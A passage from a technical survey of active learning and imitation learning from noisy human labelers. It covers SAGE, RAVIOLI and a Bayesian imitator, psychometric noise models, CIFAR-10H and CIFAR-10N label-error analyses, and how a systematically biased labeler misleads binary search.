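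Suppose the same patient comes in every day, and the doctor's margin on that patient is exactly 0, so either label is equally likely. The learner of Dekel and colleagues will request a label every day, because its estimate always lies within θ of zero. BBQ with κ = 1/2 will request roughly 1,000 labels in a million days. But BBQ requests labels just as often for a patient whom the doctor always labels the same way, while the learner of Dekel and colleagues soon stops.

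### SAGE: selective sampling with general function classes

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extended the second kind of rule from linear functions to general function classes and to more than two labels. Its algorithm, SAGE, uses an online regression procedure that updates an estimate of the labeler's probabilities after each answer. Let R be the procedure's total squared error over T rounds minus that of the best function in the class. R is about the logarithm of the number of functions in a finite class, and about d·log T for linear functions in d dimensions.

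With two labels, we can describe the labeler by f*(x) = 2η(x) − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. Its sign is the majority answer and its absolute value is the margin. Each round of SAGE has five steps.

1. An input x arrives, and the learner predicts the sign of its current estimate, f(x).
2. The learner finds the functions in the class that are still plausible. A function is plausible if its squared differences from the learner's past estimates, summed over the inputs it has asked about, stay within a budget of order R.
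3. It computes Δ, the largest gap on x between f(x) and any plausible function.
4. It asks for the label if |f(x)| is at most Δ.
5. If it gets an answer, the regression procedure updates f. Otherwise f stays the same.

If f(x) is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the majority answer is certainly +1 and the learner doesn't ask for the label. If f(x) is 0.1 with the same Δ, the true value lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so its sign is uncertain and the learner asks.

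With high probability, f* is always among the plausible functions, so f(x) and f*(x) never differ by more than Δ. When the learner doesn't ask, |f(x)| is larger than Δ, so f(x) and f*(x) must have the same sign and the prediction is the majority answer. (The published proof sketch prints "≠" between the two signs here and "=" in the equation that follows, but the argument needs the reverse.) Rounds without a question therefore add nothing to the regret.

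The remaining rounds are those with a query. If the margin is at most ε, a wrong prediction adds at most ε to the regret, so all such rounds together add at most ε·T_ε. If the margin is above ε and the prediction is wrong, f(x) and f*(x) have opposite signs, so the gap between them is at least the margin. The regret from that round is then at most the gap and, since the gap exceeds ε, at most the gap squared divided by ε. The squared gaps over all queried rounds add up to about R, so these rounds add at most about R/ε to the regret in total.

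The number of questions splits in the same way. At most T_ε of them concern inputs with a margin of ε or less. On any other queried input, the margin is at most |f(x)| + Δ, which is at most 2Δ, so Δ must be larger than ε/2. The number of rounds in which so much uncertainty can remain is about E·R/ε², where E is a measure of the class called the eluder dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds for the best choice of ε are:

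- regret: ε·T_ε + R/ε
- queries: T_ε + E·R/ε²

For a class of 1,000 functions, R is about 7. With a Massart labeler with β = 0.2, no margin is below 0.6, so T_ε is 0 for any ε below 0.6. The regret is then about 12, and the number of queries is about 19 times E, regardless of the number of rounds.

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some function in the class nearly matches f* on all the earlier inputs but differs noticeably on this one. It is of order d for linear functions and at most one less than the number of functions in a finite class. It is never smaller than the star number and can be large for the same reason. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of patient, the doctor usually answers +1 for all of them, and for each kind the class has a rival function that differs only there. Over a million rounds, any learner that asks fewer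 than about 1,000 questions has regret of order 1,000 on some version of this problem. Sekhari and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this type, so a factor like E is unavoidable in the query count. The factor doesn't appear in the regret, because SAGE asks a question whenever its prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee requires f* to belong to the class. This is stronger than the earlier requirement that some rule in the class gives the majority answer on every input, since the class must now contain the labeler's actual probabilities. If no function in the class matches how the doctor's reliability varies, f* may drop out of the plausible set and the learner can stop asking too soon. SAGE is also hard to run as written because steps 2 and 3 require a search over the whole class, which Sekhari and colleagues consider intractable for most classes beyond linear functions.

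### A million rounds under Tsybakov noise

When the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, Tsybakov's condition gives a bound on T_ε. Sekhari and colleagues proved their result for this case using a variant of SAGE that updates its query rule only at intervals. Random inputs let them replace the eluder dimension with a form of the disagreement coefficient, which is never much larger and is often smaller.

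With every other factor set to 1, T_ε is ε^ρ·T and the query bound is ε^ρ·T + 1/ε². A smaller ε shrinks the first term and inflates the second. They are equal when ε = T^(−1/(ρ+2)), which gives about T^(2/(ρ+2)) queries and a regret of about T^(1/(ρ+2)). For a million rounds, the figures are:

| Noise exponent ρ | Balancing ε | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
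| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 32 |

At ρ = 0, the condition doesn't limit the share of inputs with a margin near zero, so the learner may have to ask for a label in every round. At ρ = 1, it needs only 10,000 labels in a million rounds. Its total excess error is then 100, an average of 0.0001 per round, and the active rate for thresholds, ε^(−2/(1+ρ)), gives the same number of labels at that accuracy. Dekel and colleagues had already proved these exponents for linear models, improving on the bounds in *Linear Classification and Selective Sampling Under Low Noise Conditions* by Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile.

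In the middle row, T_ε makes up half of the query budget. It counts the 10,000 inputs with a margin of 0.01 or less, on which the labeler gives the likelier answer at most 50.5 per cent of the time. The learner therefore saves queries by skipping easy inputs.

### RAVIOLI: asking a demonstrator

In imitation learning, the labeler is a demonstrator, who answers with an action instead of a label. The learner acts in episodes of H steps, and each action helps determine the next situation, or state. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, in which the learner chooses its own actions and the demonstrator says what he or she would have done in each state the learner reaches. Their analysis assumes that the demonstrator's answers come from a good policy, without noise. RAVIOLI, the second algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, does not rely on this assumption and queries the demonstrator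 in only some states. It runs a copy of SAGE for each of the H steps.

The learner is compared with an imaginary noiseless demonstrator, who always takes the action that the real one takes most often. Applying the usual analysis of DAgger directly would require a large margin in every state the learner might reach. That requirement is hard for a person to meet. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who may be confident on an ordinary road but not in an emergency created by an unskilled learner.

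They avoid the problem by looking at the first step at which the learner and the noiseless demonstrator would act differently. Until then, both have taken the same actions from the same starting state, so both are still in the same state, which is on the noiseless demonstrator's path. If the margin there is above ε, the argument for SAGE limits how often the learner can go wrong. If the margin is ε or less, the episode may be lost, but only states on the noiseless path can cause such a loss, so margins in states the learner reaches after leaving the path don't matter.

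The margin term therefore becomes T_ε,h, the number of episodes in which the noiseless demonstrator would meet a margin of at most ε at step h. Write S for the sum of T_ε,h over all steps, and suppose for simplicity that R and E are the same at every step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- regret, measured in reward: H·S + H²·R/ε²
- queries: H·S + H²·E·R/ε²

In selective sampling, a wrong answer on a near coin flip adds at most ε to the regret, but a learner imitating a demonstrator can lose up to about H, the number of steps in an episode, because a single wrong action can spoil the rest of the episode. If 10 of 1,000 drives, each 100 steps long, contain one low-margin state on the noiseless path, those 10 states add about 1,000 to the regret bound, out of a possible reward of 100,000. The learner may also query at every remaining step after leaving the path, so the query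 bound includes the same factor H.

### Why recorded demonstrations can fail

Asking for labels state by state matters much more when the demonstrator is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues show this with a binary tree of depth H, where the demonstrator turns left or right at each step and only one final position earns extra reward. The demonstrator takes the majority action three-quarters of the time, so the margin is 1/2 everywhere and no choice is close to a coin flip.

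A recorded demonstration follows the right path to the end only if all H actions are right, which happens with probability (3/4)^H. One complete example takes about 315 demonstrations on average when H = 20, and about 1.8 million when H = 50. Shorter stretches of the path are easier to learn, but the recordings contain almost nothing about its last few steps, and one wrong action loses the reward. In the formal result, the number of demonstrations is of order 2^H. One case in its proof gives only (4/3)^H, the figure used here, which is still exponential.

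A learner that can ask questions while it acts does not have this problem. It asks at the first fork until the majority action is clear, then takes that action in later episodes and asks at the next fork. With 50 independent answers at each of 50 forks, or 2,500 in total, it finds the whole path with probability above 95 per cent. If the demonstrator never erred, one recording would be enough.

The tree is an extreme case because no error in it can be corrected. A driver who drifts out of lane, by contrast, usually steers back, and a recording of the correction is useful for training. The result shows that a large margin alone does not make recordings sufficient, but it doesn't show that every long task needs exponentially many of them.

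### The Cartpole test

Sekhari and colleagues tested their approach on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained a policy that reaches the maximum score of 500, and found that it never moves the cart more than 2 units from the center. They then built an artificial demonstrator that copies this policy within those 2 units and pushes at random beyond them. The learner was a neural network with four hidden units, and they approximated Δ instead of calculating it exactly.

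DAgger, which queries at every step, reached the top score in fewer rounds of training, but the new method made far fewer queries. With the same number of queries, the new method also outperformed a version of itself that queried at every step, even when that version received noiseless answers.

The artificial demonstrator has a margin of 1 wherever the good policy goes and 0 everywhere else, which is exactly the pattern of errors the theory allows. So the test shows that the method can ignore random advice in places it doesn't need to visit. It provides no evidence about people who make mistakes on the ordinary path, because the demonstrator never made any there.

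### Imitators that copy a random policy

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats the demonstrator as a policy that picks actions at random with certain probabilities. The learner tries to match those probabilities rather than find a majority action. The environment never resets, so a mistake can have permanent consequences.

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of possible demonstrators, such as all programs that run in linear time, and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the real demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

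1. It keeps a set of top models. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These minimum probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

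Suppose three top models of a driver put the chance of leaving at the next exit at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the chance of driving on at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so it leaves with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.2, and queries the driver with the remaining probability of 0.2. If all three models gave each action a probability of 0.5, the imitator would not query. SAGE keeps querying when two labels are equally likely, because it has to determine which is likelier. The imitator needs no margin condition because it stops querying once its models agree on the probabilities, even if those probabilities are equal.

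Cohen and colleagues proved that, if the true demonstrator is on the list with prior weight w, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds is at most A·(24/w + 12)/α³, where θ is the probability of asking in a given round and A is the number of actions. Under this limit, the imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, a probability of 1/√t in round t satisfies such a limit and produces about 2,000 questions in the first million rounds.

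With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the constant in this bound is about 5 trillion, so the limit on the number of questions does not fall below one per round until about 5 trillion rounds have passed. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

Their simulation needed far fewer questions than the bound allows. An artificial travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, and the imitator had about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which brought a request, the imitator asked 487 questions on average over 20 runs. No client left, though each would have left if they had noticed that the recommendations no longer followed the mixture they wanted. The clients liked variety, so the agent's randomness was part of the service, and a learner that always chose the most common type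 of restaurant would have driven them away.

### What each method assumes about a demonstrator who errs

| Method | Assumption about the errors | What the learner aims to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, Dekel and colleagues | The chance of each answer is linear in the input | The majority answer |
| SAGE | The chance of each answer is given by a function in a known class | The majority answer |
| RAVIOLI | As for SAGE at every step, with few small margins on the noiseless path | The majority action |
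| Bayesian imitator | Errors are part of a random policy on a countable list | The demonstrator's full mix of actions, errors included |

If a driver misses an exit one time in twenty through inattention, RAVIOLI learns to take the exit every time, because the majority action is right. The Bayesian imitator learns to miss it as often as the driver does. Cohen and colleagues present this fidelity as a safety property, and prove that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The bound falls slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so it gives little protection against events that are merely uncommon. If a driver always brakes too late, both methods learn to brake too late, because late braking is both the majority action and part of the driver's policy.

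The methods also differ when the driver's errors depend on what came before. SAGE and RAVIOLI make the usual assumption that answers are independent and depend only on the input, which for RAVIOLI means the state and the step within the episode. A driver who grows less careful from one drive to the next violates this assumption. The Bayesian imitator's models may depend on the entire history, so its list of models can include a driver who tires after two hours, but then the imitator will also learn to drive worse after two hours.

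Both methods can fail if asking a question changes the answer. RAVIOLI's model doesn't include this effect. Cohen and colleagues' limits on questions allow for it, but their results about unlikely events require that neither the demonstrator nor the environment responds to the record of who chose which action. A driver who becomes more cautious whenever the program hands over the wheel breaks that condition.

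## Are human errors concentrated on borderline cases?

Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions both let a labeler make mistakes, as long as her answers are rarely close to a coin flip. The best reason to expect this of people comes from perception experiments, where accuracy usually rises smoothly as the stimulus moves away from the boundary between two answers. The shape of this accuracy curve determines the noise exponent.

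### The psychometric function

In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly sees a circle on a screen and says whether it is left or right of center. The psychometric function gives the probability of answering "right" at each position. Its usual form, which goes back to Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, assumes that the person perceives the true position x plus a random disturbance with standard deviation σ, and answers +1 (right) if the sum is above zero. If the disturbance is normally distributed, the probability of +1 is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

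People also slip on trials that should be easy. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* gives the example of an observer who did not look at the stimulus, and who is then right half the time. If such lapses happen on a share λ of trials, the curve becomes

η(x) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)Φ(x/σ).

*Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* fits this curve to left-right judgments, using λ for half the lapse rate. Wichmann and Hill showed in 2001 that ignoring lapses can badly distort the estimated slope. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, which uses their fitting method, notes that researchers often restrict the lapse rate to between 0 and 10 per cent.

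The margin follows directly:

|2η(x) − 1| = (1 − λ)·|2Φ(x/σ) − 1|.

Close to the boundary, Φ(x/σ) is about 1/2 + 0.4x/σ, so the margin is about 0.8(1 − λ)|x|/σ. The margin is therefore at most t only within about 1.25σt/(1 − λ) on either side of the boundary. If the density of inputs there is at most p, they make up at most 2.5pσt/(1 − λ) of all inputs. This share is proportional to t, so ρ = 1. The lapse rate changes the constant but not the exponent, because lapses only compress the curve vertically. The logistic curve in Hanneke and colleagues' example is also linear near the boundary and gives the same exponent.

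Suppose the doctor's patients are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with her cut-off at 0, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.04.

| Margin at most | Chance of error at least | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 18.6% |

Massart's condition with β = 0.4 requires a margin of at least 0.2 everywhere, but the margin is smaller for 2.6 per cent of patients. The condition fails for every β below 1/2, because the margin falls to 0 at the cut-off. Tsybakov's condition holds with ρ = 1 and a constant of about 1.04.

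This doctor errs on 5.8 per cent of patients overall, and about 70 per cent of her errors fall on the fifth of patients closest to the cut-off. An active learner gets much less reliable answers from her because it concentrates its queries near the cut-off. To reach an excess error of 0.01, it must locate the cut-off to within about 0.07, and more than a third of her answers within that distance are wrong. But the margin at a distance of 0.07 is about 0.5, so about 4 answers there are enough. The learner needs about 33 answers for an excess error of 0.001 and about 330 for 0.0001. The growth in proportion to 1/ε therefore matters only at high accuracy, and for coarser targets she is hardly more difficult to learn from than a Massart labeler.

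If lapses go equally often in both directions, they multiply the number of answers needed by 1/(1 − λ)², an increase of only 9 per cent for this doctor. But a distracted labeler may favor one answer. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* allows for this by fitting separate lapse rates at the two ends of the curve. If all of the doctor's lapses produced the answer +1, the point at which her answers split evenly would move by about 0.005. The exponent would still be 1, but her majority answer would be wrong for about 0.25 per cent of patients.

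### What can change the exponent

The exponent of 1 depends on a margin that grows linearly and on inputs that are not concentrated at the boundary. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) shows more generally that, for inputs spread evenly over [0,1], a margin proportional to x^b gives ρ = 1/b.

The exponent depends just as much on the distribution of the inputs. If their density near the boundary is proportional to |x|^k, the exponent becomes (k + 1)/b, so k = 1 and a linear margin give ρ = 2. Removing doubtful items before labeling produces a distribution like this, so a high exponent may result from how the dataset was assembled rather than how people labeled it.

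For most annotation tasks, an input's distance from the class boundary is unknown. There is no agreed measure of how far a photograph is from the line between cats and dogs, for example, so researchers have to estimate this margin from the labelers' answers. That takes many labels per input, which few datasets have.

### Reading margins off repeated labels

The main exception is CIFAR-10H, which is based on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test images from 2,571 online workers, an average of 51 per image. After practicing, each worker sorted 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 14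 workers who scored below 75 per cent on these checks.

Peterson and colleagues chose these images partly because their low resolution makes people disagree. They also point out that CIFAR-10 contains many images near category boundaries, while the makers of other datasets often select good examples of each category. Error rates on sharper photographs would probably be lower.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H to compute what amounts to a margin for ten categories. For each image, they took the share of workers who gave the official label and subtracted the share who gave the most popular other label. The gap is above 0.9 for more than 80 per cent of images and below 0.3 for about 2 per cent. The doctor's corresponding figures are 81 and 4 per cent, so the psychometric curve is a reasonable first approximation to this crowd.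 The Massart noise assumption with β = 0.35 would fail on up to about 2 per cent of the images.

These figures don't establish the noise exponent. If the share of images with a gap of at most t followed a power law between 0.3 and 0.9, its exponent would be at most about 2.1. But the same calculation gives 1.4 for the doctor, whose true exponent is 1. It overestimates hers because her margin levels off away from the cut-off. The exponent depends on very small margins, which 51 answers per image are too few to measure. When answers split evenly between two categories, the observed gap is typically off by about 0.14. Measuring a margin of 0.05 would take about 400 answers per image.

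Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, estimated the exponent on CIFAR-10. They counted the images whose two likeliest categories differ in probability by at most t, at many values of t up to 0.9, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 1.04 and the constant 0.23, with an R² of 0.99. The exponent agrees closely with the psychometric prediction, but the probabilities came from a neural network trained on the official labels, and Peterson and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the ordinary way don't reproduce human uncertainty. The fitted curve puts the gap at 0.3 or less on about 6.6 per cent of images, more than three times the share for people. The high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each count includes all the images counted at smaller values of t.

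CIFAR-10H also describes a crowd, so it can't reveal whether any one worker would waver if asked again.

### Errors spread across easy images

In CIFAR-10N, described in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), three online workers labeled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A single worker's label is wrong 17 to 18 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of the three is wrong on 9.03 per cent of images. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) reports a single-worker error rate of only about 4.8 per cent for CIFAR-10H, after correcting known mistakes in the official labels.

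Both sets of images come from the same collection, so differences in difficulty can't plausibly explain a nearly fourfold gap. Working conditions are a likelier explanation. Peterson and colleagues paid 0.75 cents per image and checked whether workers were attentive. Wei and colleagues paid a base rate of 0.3 cents, gave bonuses to workers who completed more tasks than average, and rejected only those whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern. If the extra errors come from haste, they should occur on easy images as well as hard ones.

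We can check this with the published rates. At least one of the three labels is wrong on 40.21 per cent of images, so all three are right on 59.79 per cent. Suppose the three workers err independently.

- If every image had the same error rate, all three would be right on about 56 per cent of images.
- If all the errors fell on images that workers get wrong half the time, all three would be right on about 69 per cent.

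The observed figure is much closer to the first. One mixture that reproduces it has an error rate of 50 per cent on about 15 per cent of the images and 12 per cent on the rest, so more than half of the errors fall on the easier images. Other mixtures fit too, but the errors can't be confined to a small set of images that labelers get wrong about half the time.

Errors on easy inputs do limited damage to the theory, because neither margin condition requires errors to cluster at the boundary. A labeler who errs 12 per cent of the time on every input satisfies Massart's condition. In a task with two possible answers, that error rate on easy inputs corresponds to λ = 0.24, which raises the number of answers needed by a factor of about 1.7 but doesn't change the exponent.

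The workers also sometimes agreed on a label that differed from the official one. All three gave the same label on 60.27 per cent of images, and all three matched the official label on 0.48 percentage points fewer. The difference is about 240 images, on which either the workers shared a mistake or the official label was wrong.

### Tests of whether the individual image matters

Much research on label noise assumes that errors depend only on the true category, so that every truck is equally likely to be mislabeled as a car. The margin conditions allow the error rate to vary between images. The evidence favors such variation, although some of the tests are too weak to fully support their published conclusions.

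Labelers' errors depend on the image's category. Workers in CIFAR-10N often confused cars with trucks, and when they mislabeled an animal, they mostly chose another animal. In CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 categories and one worker per image, 40.20 per cent of labels are wrong, and about a fifth of the snakes and worms have each other's label.

Wei and colleagues looked for differences within each category by using a neural network to sort its images into five clusters by visual features. They compared the workers' errors in each cluster with synthetic errors that had the same overall pattern but did not depend on the image. The two differed significantly (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). That p-value overstates the evidence, because the ten repetitions behind it altered the images but reused the same human labels. The test also compares clusters instead of single images, because three labels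 are too few to estimate one image's error rate.

Comparing trained networks provides better evidence. If workers' errors depended only on an image's category, a network trained on their labels should do as well as one trained on the synthetic labels. With standard training, networks trained on synthetic labels were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those trained on labels from single workers or majority votes. The gap was 9 points for a set that used a wrong label wherever any worker had supplied one. Wei and colleagues suggest that workers tend to mislabel misleading images, and that networks learn these errors more easily. On CIFAR-100N, the gap was only 1.2 points, and some training methods reversed it.

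Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets*, trained 32 students to recognize six kinds of scene, such as forests, freeways and runways, in aerial photographs. Each student then labeled the same 240 images, each shown for at most two seconds. A statistical model showed clear differences in errors between categories, with the fewest errors on airplanes.

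Peng and colleagues' direct evidence that error rates differed between images is that box plots showed outliers in five of the six categories. This evidence is weak, because even if all 40 images in a category had the same error rate of 5 per cent, a box plot based on 32 answers per image could easily flag two or three images by chance. They also moved each student's errors to random images in the same category and trained networks on the altered labels. These networks' mistakes resembled the student's less closely than those of networks trained on the original labels (p < 0.001), which suggests that the original placement mattered. The networks trained on the altered labels were also slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

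Gu and colleagues tried to imitate human errors by using imperfect neural networks as artificial labelers. They increased the share of human errors in CIFAR-10H to match the networks' error rate, then compared the two sets of answers on each image, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. At the lowest error rate, 13 per cent, the distance from the human answers was 0.180 for the networks, 0.196 for errors that depended only on the category, and 0.207 for errors spread evenly. Taking the image into account reduced the distance, but most of it remained.

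In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (June 2026), Islam, Kristiadi and Milani degraded images with blur, fog, frost and other effects, then had four neural networks label them. The labels came closest to CIFAR-10H under mild weather effects and mild digital distortions. With light frost, the distance from CIFAR-10H was 0.133, compared with 0.180 for the networks of Gu and colleagues at a similar error rate.

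This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. The rival method's figures are identical to those Gu and colleagues published using the enlarged set of human errors, so the two distances may not be based on the same human data. Low noise also reduces the distance. Perfectly clean labels would be only about 0.05 from CIFAR-10H, because the distance would equal the workers' own error rate. A small distance therefore doesn't show that a method errs on the same images as people.

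### Slips, ambiguity and error

A wrong answer on one of a test's easiest items may be a lapse, but it can also come from poor sensitivity or from an item that isn't easy enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts an error as a lapse only if it would remain however strong the stimulus became. *Psychophysics with children* measured lapses with 16 very easy trials. Most children made no errors, and most of the others made one or two. One error in 16 corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5 per cent, since an inattentive child still guesses right half the time. With so few trials, the estimate for any one child is very rough.

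In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed dividing items into easy cases, which annotators label reliably, and hard cases, where their answers may reflect personal leanings toward one category. Suppose that hard cases make up 2 per cent of inputs and that answers to them split evenly. The share of inputs with margin at most t then never falls below 2 per cent, however small t becomes, so Tsybakov's condition fails for every ρ above 0.

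A learner loses no accuracy on these evenly split inputs, but it may waste queries on them. In a stream of a million inputs, T_ε, the number of rounds with a margin of at most ε, would be at least 20,000 for every ε. The query bound for SAGE could never fall below 20,000, and it would grow in proportion to the length of the stream. CIFAR-10H can't rule out such inputs, because with only 51 answers per image, a small group of evenly split images looks much like a group with small margins.

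Researchers also dispute whether such a split contains any error at all. Gruber and colleagues, who separate annotation error from plausible variation, cite Beigman Klebanov and Beigman as an example of work that treats disagreement mainly as noise. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of how two legal experts annotated cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compares several classifications of disagreement. These classifications separate ambiguity and subjectivity from noise, such as careless annotation or a faulty interface.

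Annotator error is difficult to distinguish from real ambiguity in practice. Gruber and colleagues describe the usual reasoning as circular, because researchers infer that a task is subjective from the disagreement among annotators, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is error. They credit Weber-Genzel and colleagues with a way to avoid this, in which annotators explain their labels and then judge in a second round whether each label and its explanation are valid. A label that fails the second round is probably a mistake. This takes more work than simply repeating the labeling, but repetition alone can't show whether an annotator was careless or the item was ambiguous.

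Some apparent errors occur because the instructions allow only one label for a picture that contains two of the categories. Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish" but which annotators often label "man". The image may be clear to everyone, and the annotators' answers could be nearly unanimous and still count as errors.

### A model's boundary and a person's difficulty

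When a doctor labels cases using a single scale, such as a test score, the cases closest to the cut-off are the hardest for the doctor and, eventually, for the learner. The same may not be true of photographs and text, but *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) makes a similar assumption when it treats agreement among most annotators as a sign that an example is probably far from the model's boundary.

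Difficulty for a model and difficulty for human labelers are only loosely related. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) examined medical texts in which crowd workers had marked descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes. It scored each training sentence's difficulty by comparing a model's predictions with the crowd's annotations. The correlation between these scores and agreement among the workers was only 0.30 to 0.34, so one measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

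Zhang and Evans found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images. The images they misclassified were harder than average for people, but the typical gap between the official label and its closest rival was still about 0.8, so most of the mistakes were on images that people find easy. The 2 per cent of images on which people were least certain accounted for about 8 per cent of one classifier's errors, and skipping them raised its accuracy only from 89.7 to 90.3 per cent.

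A model can be uncertain because it has seen too few labels. In the earlier binary search, the learner's first query is at 0.5, before it has any information about where the doctor's cut-off of 0.3 lies. A doctor with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.04 answers that query correctly about 96 per cent of the time, because it is 0.2 away from the cut-off. Conversely, the web page that sells basketball jerseys shares so much vocabulary with ordinary basketball pages that a model may classify it with confidence, while the annotator can't decide whether it belongs.

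When the cases a person finds hard lie away from the model's boundary, the mismatch can help an active learner, because the informative queries may be easy for the person to label. But it causes trouble for methods that infer the labeler's reliability from the model, such as the linear methods of Dekel and colleagues. No choice of weights then describes the labeler correctly, and the learner may stop requesting labels too soon.

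## What happens when people share the same mistake?

In CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N, a majority vote over a few more answers per image would correct most of the errors. Extra answers don't help when a labeler makes the same mistake every time she sees an input, or when most labelers make it. Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions give little protection against this systematic bias, because an answer that is always wrong is as far from a coin flip as one that is always right.

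Two examples show how differently a bias can affect a learner. In both, patients' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the disease begins at a score of 0.50, and the doctor always gives the same answer to the same question.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

Suppose the doctor calls patients ill only from 0.55 upward. Like the earlier doctor with a cut-off of 0.4, she has a margin of 1 everywhere and satisfies every noise condition with zero noise. The learner can locate her cut-off with about seven questions, but the rule it learns will still misclassify about 5 per cent of patients, however many more questions it asks.

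A passive learner reaches the same 5 per cent, but needs many more labels. The bias therefore sets the same minimum error for both active and passive learning.

### A reversed band

Suppose the doctor uses the correct cut-off of 0.50 but reverses her answers for scores from 0.20 to 0.26, perhaps because she once learned a mistaken rule. She mislabels 6 per cent of patients, hardly more than before. Her margin is still 1 everywhere, but no threshold reproduces her answers, so Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions both fail. Binary search then proceeds as follows.

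| Score asked about | Answer | Correct? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | Yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | +1 | No | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | −1 | Yes | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | −1 | Yes | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.219 | +1 | No | 0.1875 to 0.219 |
| 0.203 | +1 | No | 0.1875 to 0.203 |
| 0.195 | −1 | Yes | 0.195 to 0.203 |

The learner settles on a threshold near 0.20 and misclassifies 30 per cent of patients, five times the doctor's error rate. It cannot detect the error from the answers, because a threshold of 0.20 agrees with all seven. Asking again about 0.25, or about a nearby score such as 0.24, would produce the same answer.

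A passive learner does much better here. Of 100 random labels, about 24 fall between 0.26 and 0.50, where the doctor correctly answers −1, and about 6 fall in the band. A threshold at 0.20 contradicts the first 24 labels, while a threshold at 0.50 contradicts only the 6 in the band, so the best fit lies close to 0.50.

The selective sampling method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner goes wrong only if the first patient with a score between 0.20 and 0.50 falls in the band, which has a probability of 0.06/0.30, or 20 per cent. Otherwise the learner receives a correct −1 from above the band and never requests a label inside it. The average error over many runs is 6 per cent, the same as the doctor's, but four in five runs end close to zero and the rest end at 30 per cent.

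### What survives for agnostic methods

A² and similar algorithms can handle the reversed band because they compare error rates before dropping a candidate threshold. The thresholds 0.20 and 0.50 disagree with the doctor on 24 and 6 per cent of patients, a gap that a few dozen labels will usually reveal. Once the learner has dropped the candidates below 0.26, it asks only about patients she labels correctly and can proceed almost as fast as with a noise-free labeler. It needs far fewer labels than the worst-case bound of order ν²/ε² suggests.

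However, the guarantee covers only disagreement with her labels, which the learned rule will contradict on a share of at most ν + ε of inputs. If the correct rule is in the class and her labels are wrong on a share *b* of inputs, then ν is at most *b*, and the learned rule is wrong on at most 2*b* + ε. For the reversed band, this bound is 12 per cent plus ε, although the learner gets within ε of the truth.

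A wider band brings the error close to the ceiling. If the doctor reverses her answers from 0.20 to 0.36, the correct threshold disagrees with her on 16 per cent of patients, while a threshold at 0.20 disagrees on 14 per cent. The threshold at 0.20 therefore fits her labels best, but it is wrong about 30 per cent of patients. A passive learner with unlimited labels will choose it too. The agnostic guarantee holds throughout. This rule becomes the best fit when the upper end of the band reaches 0.35, halfway from its lower end to the true cut-off. A band that touches the cut-off shifts the best rule however narrow it is, since a doctor who reverses her answers from 0.44 to 0.50 is using a cut-off of 0.44.

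### Biased errors in a word-sense task

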